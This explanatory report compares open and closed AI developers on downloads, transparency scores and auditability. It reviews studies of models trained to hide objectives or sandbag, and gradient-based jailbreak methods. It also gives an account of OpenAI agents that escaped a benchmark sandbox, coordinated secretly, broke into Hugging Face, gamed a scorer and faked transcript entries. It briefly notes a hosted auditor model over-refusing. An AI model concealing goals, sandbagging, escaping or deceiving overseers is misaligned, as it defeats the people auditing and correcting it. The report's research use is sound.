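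Qwen has 46 per cent of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data and 4.6 per cent in the data from Longpre and colleagues, who measured an earlier period. Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and other types of model, which makes their figure more relevant to competition among language models. They also count every request for a file, including repeated ones, so their figure includes more automated downloads. Neither figure measures how much a model is used after it is downloaded, for example by a company that downloads it once and serves it to a million customers. Both figures also leave out downloads from other websites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

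Download and gateway data also differ on which open-weight developer leads. Qwen has by far the most downloads, while DeepSeek had the most tokens of any open-weight developer on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand explain that Qwen offers many small models and DeepSeek mainly large ones. About three-quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more, so most downloads are of models far from the frontier.

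DeepSeek had a large lead in open-weight usage on OpenRouter. From November 2024 to November 2025, its models processed 14.4 trillion of the 33.8 trillion tokens attributed to the ten largest open-weight developers, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The HHI, a measure of market concentration, was about 2,370 among those ten. Including smaller developers would lower it slightly, but usage was still far from evenly spread. DeepSeek's lead shrank during the year, and by the end no single model had more than a quarter of the open-weight tokens.

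### Who owns the computers

Longpre and colleagues report that half of the models people downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 406 million parameters or fewer. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion, and anyone without the hardware for a model that large has to rent computers or pay a company that already runs it.

The owners of large data centres can therefore earn money from open-weight models they did not develop. Nolan cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August 2026 to let them offer Kimi K3 to their cloud customers. Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue, which would leave the cloud companies at least 70 per cent. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal. The same newsletter links to reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for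 distributing open weights.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, lists about 500 AI supercomputers (large clusters of chips suitable for training models) from 2019 to early 2025. Over that period, companies' share of the listed computing performance rose from about 40 to about 80 per cent, while the share held by governments and universities fell. About 75 per cent of the performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

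The researchers estimate that their list covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, because owners often say little about their machines. If companies are more secretive than universities, their true share was even higher than the list shows. The study also records only who owned the computers, and an AI developer may rent most of the machines it uses to train its models.

The 80 per cent figure shows that few universities or public bodies could train a frontier model on their own machines. It does not measure closed AI, since the companies that train open-weight models also need large clusters.

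## What developers disclose about their models

Owners of AI supercomputers say little about their machines, and most AI developers say little about how they use such machines to train models. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have counted what developers disclose in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can support many products.) In the latest count, developers who release their models' weights disclosed more on average than closed developers. But the best-known open-weight developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, disclosed less than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

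### How the index works

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators apply to the company's flagship model as of May 2025. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. One example from each group:

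- Data size: does the developer say how much data it used to build the model?
- Train-test overlap: does it measure and publish how much of its test material was also in the training data?
- Safe harbor: does it publish its policy on legal action against outsiders who test the model in good faith?

Five companies earned the point for data size, and none earned the point for train-test overlap.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report covering every indicator. The researchers compiled reports for six others themselves, using company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. They also ran an AI agent, which found information they had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company. Some of what it found was irrelevant, so people had to check all of it.

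Two researchers independently scored each indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and could correct them or disclose more. This stage raised the average score by almost 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of that difference is real, because the seven also scored higher (4.6 points against 3.5) on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the weights are public. But a company that writes its own report can also add facts the researchers would never have found, such as how it organises its staff.

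### The 2025 scores

| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Downloadable | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Downloadable | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
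| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Downloadable | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Downloadable | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Downloadable | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition of the index. The Stanford centre that runs it has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say did not affect the results.

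Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Only IBM and Writer said how much computation their final training run took. The companies at the top of the table are not at the frontier of capability, and Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computation are the most secretive about how much they used.

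These scores are already old, since every leading developer has replaced its model in the table. Moonshot and Z.ai, which made the strongest open-weight models of 2026, have no scores. No newer edition seems to exist, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the third edition as current in October.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025 (the paper's summary gives 40). Most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, although Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents it as a decline across the industry.

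Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index, and their scores fell by only 5 to 6 points on average. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 average by 8.5 points. The rest of the decline, about 3 points, occurred because the companies that left the index had scored above average in 2024.

Even the fall of 5 to 6 points is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones, adapted 36 from old ones, and made several of those 36 stricter. In 2024, for example, a company earned a point for describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. The researchers did not rescore the 2024 reports on the new indicators, so nobody can say how many points companies lost because of the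 stricter rules.

The change in method also affected the earlier rise. In 2023 the researchers relied on public documents, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies revealed new information on about 17 indicators each. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports then fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

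Stricter indicators can't explain all of the changes, since Writer gained 16 points and IBM gained 31 under the same rules. Meta fell from 60 to 31, partly because it published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Its 2024 entry was an open-weight model, but its 2025 flagship was closed, and it earned no points for disclosures about that model's data or computing power. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and no longer named its computing provider, which it had identified as Microsoft Azure in 2024. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it used. Some companies clearly became more secretive, but the drop in the headline average greatly exaggerates the trend.

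### Whether open developers disclose more

The five developers with downloadable flagship models averaged 50 points, and the eight closed developers averaged 35. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is correlated with transparency but does not guarantee it.

The correlation is weaker than those averages suggest. Without IBM, the open average drops to 39. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scored 32, while the closed median is 37. Open developers also earn one of the 100 points by definition, because it is awarded for releasing the weights.

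Who a company sells to seems to matter more than whether its weights are open. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, and the seven that also serve consumers averaged 30. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it, so they have reason to ask what went into it. Writer, which keeps its weights closed, scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek or Meta.

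Comparing the best-known developers on each side is more useful for oversight of the most capable models. The table gives their average share of the available points on nine topics, calculated from the scores that Wan and colleagues published.

| Topic | Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba (open) | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 8% |
| Computing power used | 26% | 4% |
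| Size and content of training data | 20% | 0% |
| Where training data came from | 22% | 22% |
| Risks | 13% | 47% |
| Safeguards in the model | 7% | 67% |
| Monitoring after release | 10% | 57% |
| How much and how people use it | 0% | 27% |
| Who uses it, and with what effect | 5% | 24% |

Open developers disclosed much more than closed developers about things like the model's size and design, though anyone with the weights could work out much of this. They also disclosed somewhat more about computing power. All three open developers stated how much training data they used, which was their only advantage on data. They were no better than the closed developers at saying where the data came from.

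Closed developers disclosed far more than open ones about risks, safeguards and what happens after release. Part of the reason may be that a developer can't track a model that other people run on their own machines. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also offer their models through their own apps and APIs, where they could count usage. For some indicators, the researchers also gave a point to companies that said they lacked the information and named who had it.

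Each group has only three companies, so one company's habits can change a figure a great deal. Anthropic, for instance, earned three of the four points its group received for usage data. But the differences on safeguards and monitoring are large enough to make clear that a company that releases its weights doesn't automatically disclose its other records.

### Grading the parts of a release

The Transparency Index mostly counts statements. Other projects grade the parts of a model that a developer has released.

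The Model Openness Framework comes from LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It has three classes, and each includes everything in the class before it:

- Class III (Open Model) requires the weights and documents such as a description of the model's design, a technical report and test results, as Speech Technology's *Standards for Openness in AI Models* explains.
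- Class II (Open Tooling Model) adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I (Open Science Model) adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and copies of the weights saved during training.

LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025) requires a suitable open licence for every part that a class requires, so a single missing part can keep a model out of that class. Generative AI Commons, which develops the framework, says Class II lets outsiders check a developer's benchmark claims, but it lists auditing of the whole process only under Class I.

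The European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rates openness by degree instead of sorting models into classes. It grades 14 components, including the data and weights of both the original model and the version people use, the training code, several kinds of documentation and the licences. A model that lacks one component still gets credit for the others.

DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3 are both downloadable, but their developers disclose very different amounts about them. DeepSeek-R1 was the leading open-weight reasoning model of early 2025. OLMo 3 comes from Ai2, a research institute that tries to publish everything another team would need to repeat its work.

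| Component | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published |
| Data for the main training | Size only | Published |
| Data for later training | Withheld | Published |
| Training code | Withheld | Published |
| Model Openness Framework (estimate) | Class III at best | Probably Class I |
| Position in the European index, August 2026 | About 66th of 123 | About 4th |

The class estimates come from applying the framework's rules to what each developer has published, and are not official ratings. The positions reflect openness only if the European Open Source AI Index still lists its models in order of openness, as it did in 2025.

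The European index's team called DeepSeek's models "too closed to enable serious auditing or scientific scrutiny" in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum. That is a fair judgement of how much outsiders can learn about the training, though they can still test the weights.

DeepSeek has kept the same policy since. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* gives the later DeepSeek V3.2 a score of zero on disclosure of its main training data. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b also gets zero for data, although its licence gets the same top mark as OLMo 3's.

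Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has little reason to play down its progress. It examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that none included the information about training data that the official definition of open-source AI requires. Training code is also scarce across the industry. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports Stanford's finding that most of the notable models it tracked were released without their training code.

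The two indices can rank the same models in opposite order. IBM's Granite 3.3 scored 95 on the Transparency Index and DeepSeek-R1 scored 32. In the European index's July 2025 ranking, DeepSeek-R1 was about ten places above Granite 3.3, which came roughly 56th of 99. Much of the difference probably comes from the indices' different criteria. IBM told the Transparency Index's researchers a great deal about its licensed data, costs and customers, none of which the European index grades separately. According to Stanford HAI, IBM also lets outside parties such as auditors see its training data. That earns a point in the Transparency Index, but the European index grades whether the data is available to everyone.

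### Whether a low score means poor oversight

A company can show inspectors information it doesn't publish, as IBM does with auditors. Anthropic gave no information on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying it was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons, such as that rivals could copy its methods or that attackers could use details of its data sources to plant harmful material. These reasons apply much less to an inspector who is bound to secrecy, so a company could score badly on the indicators and still be well inspected.

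A high score doesn't guarantee good oversight either. The researchers use the company's own report and public documents to judge whether a statement answers the question. If a company misstated its energy use and nothing public contradicted it, the false figure would earn the same point as a true one.

Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. No company discloses train-test overlap, so outsiders also can't tell how much of a good result comes from questions the model saw in training. With OLMo 3, outsiders could search the training data for the test questions.

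Every point also counts the same, though an inspector would value some much more than others. All 13 companies earned points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Those two points add as much to a score as the two that only IBM earned, for letting a third party examine its training data and for describing that data well enough for someone to rebuild it.

The score also doesn't depend on how good a company's policies are. Seven companies earned a point for publishing risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would restrict or withhold a model. A company could raise its thresholds, publish the new ones and keep the point. This matters in practice because companies do loosen their commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned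 with the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety promises. No company got more than a C+ on the institute's own index, which grades safety practices.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs tested their models' risks before release and published the results at the time. Those four and Amazon also named the outside parties they hired to assess risks. Google, Meta, Alibaba and xAI did not, so the public can't tell whether they hired anyone.

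## What auditors can find with and without the weights

When developers let outsiders test a model before release, the testers can generally only query it, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying is not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers have since tested that argument by planting hidden behaviours in models and measuring who finds them. The results partly support it, but tools that read a model's internal activity have done less well than the argument implied.

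### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but she can't prove that no such input exists, because there are too many possible inputs to try. When a hosted system refuses a dangerous request, she also may not be able to tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters if someone later steals the weights, because the filter isn't part of them.

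An auditor with the weights can compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each part of the input would raise or lower the chance of a chosen output. She can use them to choose which changes to try when searching for text that makes the model ignore its safety training. If she could only query the model, she would have to guess strings and test them. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so some methods use the gradient to shortlist replacement words and then test those. The strings they find often look like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to type.

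Open-weight models have also helped people test closed ones. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed models.

White-box access also lets auditors disturb the model's internal activity directly, which can expose faults that are hard to trigger with any input. They can fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back. It often does, so a refusal is weak evidence that the ability is gone.

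Auditors who have the weights still need the training data and internal records. With the data, they can trace a fault to its source and sometimes discover faults they would otherwise miss. For example, researchers who searched widely used training sets found material related to child abuse that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any audit needs at least query access, because querying shows how the whole system behaves in practice, works on any kind of model, and carries less risk than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so its position is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. Some companies have made stronger claims for querying. While lobbying over the AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code,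 such as input/output tests. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

### "This model has no hidden objective"

A hidden objective is an aim that shapes a model's answers but that the model doesn't disclose. Suppose a developer says its model has none, and an auditor sends 10,000 ordinary requests and sees nothing suspicious. If those requests are a fair sample of what users send, she can be 95 per cent confident that any such aim visibly affects fewer than about 3 answers in 10,000. (For n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n.) But if the aim visibly affects only one answer in a million, her test had only about a 1 per cent chance of catching it.

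Her sample may also leave out the trigger. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and to respond normally to everyone else. An auditor who never claims to be one could query the model many times without discovering this behavior.

Auditors can also raise false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used an AI auditor that had no list of possible aims to choose from. When it read an ordinary Llama model's answers to direct questions, it correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk only 8 per cent of the time. It typically said the model was trying to maximise user engagement, an aim vague enough to fit almost any chatbot. Different instructions to the model raised the share of correct conclusions to about half.

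Other kinds of access would help with different parts of the claim:

| Access | What the auditor could do | What she could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Look for answers that serve an unexplained aim | An aim exists, or it rarely shows in requests like those she tried |
| Gradients and internal activity | Search for triggers, and for concepts that have no place in the conversation | A find is a lead to confirm by other means; finding nothing is only as reassuring as the tools are good |
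| Fine-tuning | Train the model to cooperate and see what changes | The model was holding something back, though not necessarily why |
| Training data and records | Check whether anything in training described or rewarded such an aim | Where an aim came from; a clean record can't exclude an aim that nobody intended |

Even with all four, she could not prove the claim, but she could greatly reduce her chance of missing a particular kind of hidden aim.

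### Four teams and one concealed aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a test in which the researchers knew the model's hidden aim but the auditors did not. The researchers trained the model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Of the four teams that investigated, the three with access to the weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which had neither, did not.

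The result fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams are too few to show much. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. No result from this design could have been more convincing. With eight teams split evenly and four bound to fail, the chance that those four would all be the teams without access would have been 1 in 70 by luck alone.

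The experiment also varied access to the weights and to the training data at the same time. The model had learned its aim from the training data, so a team could in principle have found the aim there without the weights. In that case, the result would show the value of disclosing data, and an open-weight model with secret data would be little better for auditors than a closed one.

A later study of the same model helps separate the two. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built at Anthropic, that puts a model's internal activity into words. One copy of the model describes a snapshot of the activity, and a second copy tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, which pushes the descriptions to carry real information.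 AI agents with this tool found the root of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents without it. They could find it without the training data, so for this model, internal activity was sometimes enough.

However, the tool makes things up. Given a text about a royal dynasty, it may name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

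### A game with innocent models

The 2025 teams examined only a model with a hidden problem, so their success doesn't show how often they would have raised a false alarm about a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, added harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

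The auditing team first had 160 person-hours to query the five models and read their internal activity. It judged one model correctly, while random guessing would average 2.5. The team identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

Querying failed largely because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a genuinely weaker model. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagger but also reacted to the innocent models' odd habits. In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers' full ability, and the team caught the sandbagger it had missed. But training sometimes improved the innocent models too, and the team still judged only two of the five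 correctly.

The game had only one auditing team and two sandbaggers, so it can't give reliable success rates, but it suggests that full access doesn't guarantee success against a determined adversary. The most useful method, fine-tuning, doesn't require publishing the weights, since a developer can let auditors fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers.

### Tools that need the weights against tools that don't

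AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so it can repeat each investigation many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the model not to confess using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct.

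| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Needs internal access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Opening words put into the model's own answer | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The tools that needed internal access did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse than plain chat did. Honesty steering did the most harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent then followed false leads.

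The study by Cywiński and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained models to keep a secret, such as the user's gender, and had a smaller AI model try to guess it. Starting the trained model's reply with the opening words of a confession revealed the secret more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the three settings. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, but less.

Outsiders can use the three successful query tools in AuditBench only if they have downloaded the model or the developer allows it. The tools require control over the exact text the model receives, including the parts that a chat product normally writes itself. Cywiński and colleagues describe some of these methods as going beyond standard API access. The plain-chat figure of 35.5 per cent is therefore the better guide to what a member of the public could find in a closed model.

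The comparison also depends on how much work went into each tool. A second AI model wrote batches of varied prompts for the three query tools in the table. When the agent had to write its own prompts, those tools did no better than chat. Tools for reading internal activity might improve with similar help. An auditor with the weights can also query the model, so she can use both kinds of tool.

A different technique gives auditors who have the weights a large advantage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. On 33 test models, an agent given this comparison was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The method needs both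 versions of the model, and even a developer who publishes weights may not provide both. The researchers also suspect that the result is partly an artefact of training the test models on a single narrow subject, because mixing in unrelated data removed most of the traces.

### Planted behaviours may be too easy to read

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) followed up that suspicion by using seven methods to train three harmless quirks into models, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but the models still differed greatly in how easily tools could read the quirk from their internal activity. The most realistic method, which included the quirk in the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, often produced models that were harder to read.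 Quirks that one model had picked up from another's outputs were much harder still to read. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not hold for frontier models.

The most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently inferred the range from the names instead of calculating it.

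They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools that read internal activity, including the one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, improved its predictions. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them as cause and effect. A planted quirk stands out in the internal activity because nothing in the prompt explains it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so the agent learns little from finding it again in the internal activity.

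This is a serious problem for the claim that access to weights already gives auditors much more insight, but it doesn't settle the value of all white-box methods. The agent could read internal activity but not alter it, because altering it would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Auditors also most want these tools for questions that editing a prompt can't cleanly settle, such as whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more signs of such suspicion in test conversations than in real ones, which is encouraging, but nobody can confirm whether the model suspected a test in any individual case.

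Evidence is mixed on whether access to the weights helps auditors find social bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) altered models' internal activity and often found substantial bias where a standard query test showed little. A different query test then confirmed the risk, so better queries alone might have found it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use. Three white-box tools all helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made the agent worse at finding age bias.

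### Whether anyone can repeat the audit

Two laboratories can confirm that they have identical copies of a downloaded model, and each copy stays the same until someone alters the file. The provider of a hosted model can change it without renaming it, and people querying it see only the answers.

Several cases from 2026 show how this can disrupt a test. Anthropic's app passes some requests for Claude Fable 5 to an older model, and a government order temporarily cut off all access to Fable 5. Refusals can interfere too. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the hosted Claude Sonnet model that served as auditor refused so many requests on some topics that the researchers had to replace it with Claude Haiku 4.5 for part of the study.

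Badly hosted open-weight models cause the same problem, but a tester who doubts the host can run the weights herself, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With a closed model, she has no reference copy to compare against. A developer could solve much of this problem by keeping dated versions available and letting auditors verify which one they are testing, though it would have to do both for as long as anyone wanted to repeat the tests.

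### A few chosen auditors or many independent researchers

These benefits don't strictly require publication, because a developer can give auditors structured access, which lets them analyse the weights without taking a copy. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors write their tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data.

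Such a system is hard to design because certain combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs to be able to object to a request, and somebody has to decide whether the objection is fair. But the security risk need not be unusual. Casper and colleagues point out that rivals regularly recruit a developer's staff, who may take more know-how with them than an auditor would.

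For a single audit of a frontier model, structured access could work better than publishing the weights. The auditors could start before release and examine the most capable model, rather than an open model that matches it several months later. But the developer still chooses the auditors unless a law requires otherwise.

Independent researchers also test whether the auditing methods work. AuditBench and the sandbagging game both used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Szablewski and colleagues needed more than weights to add a quirk during a model's original training, and could do so only because Ai2 had published the data and the whole training process for its OLMo models.

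Published models also let researchers catch each other's mistakes. In the first draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues overestimated how well white-box tools reveal secrets, because they had trained two sets of models on too narrow a range of data. Minder and colleagues used some of the models from the project to show that narrow training leaves readable traces. Cywiński and colleagues then retrained the two sets with ten times as much unrelated data as data containing the secrets, and the tools' advantage shrank.

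Some independent work needs only API access. Each prompt-editing investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2, and the method works on any model that a researcher can query. But if a tool reads a model's internal activity, outsiders can't test it on a closed frontier model. Anthropic used its description tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and published versions of the tool for open models, so other researchers can examine the method on those models. Only people with access to Opus 4.6's internals can check whether the tool described them correctly.

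## How outsiders have inspected closed systems in practice

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when they escaped the test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to work out what the models had done. Their report is probably the most detailed account outsiders have published of events inside a closed developer. OpenAI chose the investigators, agreed on the questions with them and could remove material from the report.

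### Six days at OpenAI

The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the system they installed software from, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

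OpenAI asked for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark had contributed.

| | What the investigators got | Limits |
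|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August | OpenAI had first planned on two days |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | OpenAI set the dates |
| Messages | 1.2 million entries, making up more than 70,000 messages and files | The agents also communicated in other places |
| Agent records | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw written reasoning | Most had small gaps |
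| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 of free use | They could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Company systems | Data on request | No direct access |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope |
| Publication | A public report of 91 pages | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

The second and third visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted this weakness in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule: every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the message board.

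They could then test OpenAI's selection by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test would not catch anything missing from both, but auditors who see only what a company selects for them can't run even this test.

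The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours worked out how to calculate the flags. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not set up that check, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, without attacking Hugging Face.

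About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries that recorded a different command from the one the agent had run. The investigators found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but the result is still worrying for auditors, who rely on such transcripts as their main evidence.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the analysis. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. Using another company's model would have avoided this particular conflict of interest, but would presumably have required OpenAI to let a rival process its transcripts.

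OpenAI limited the public report to 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained the research model. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

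METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the report's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents.

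The commenter has a point about the scope. The investigators had good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They were not asked whether OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes were adequate, and they did not see OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, before publication. That report says the guardrails on OpenAI's commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR thought OpenAI's cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was out of scope. The investigation also did not cover the week after 13 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

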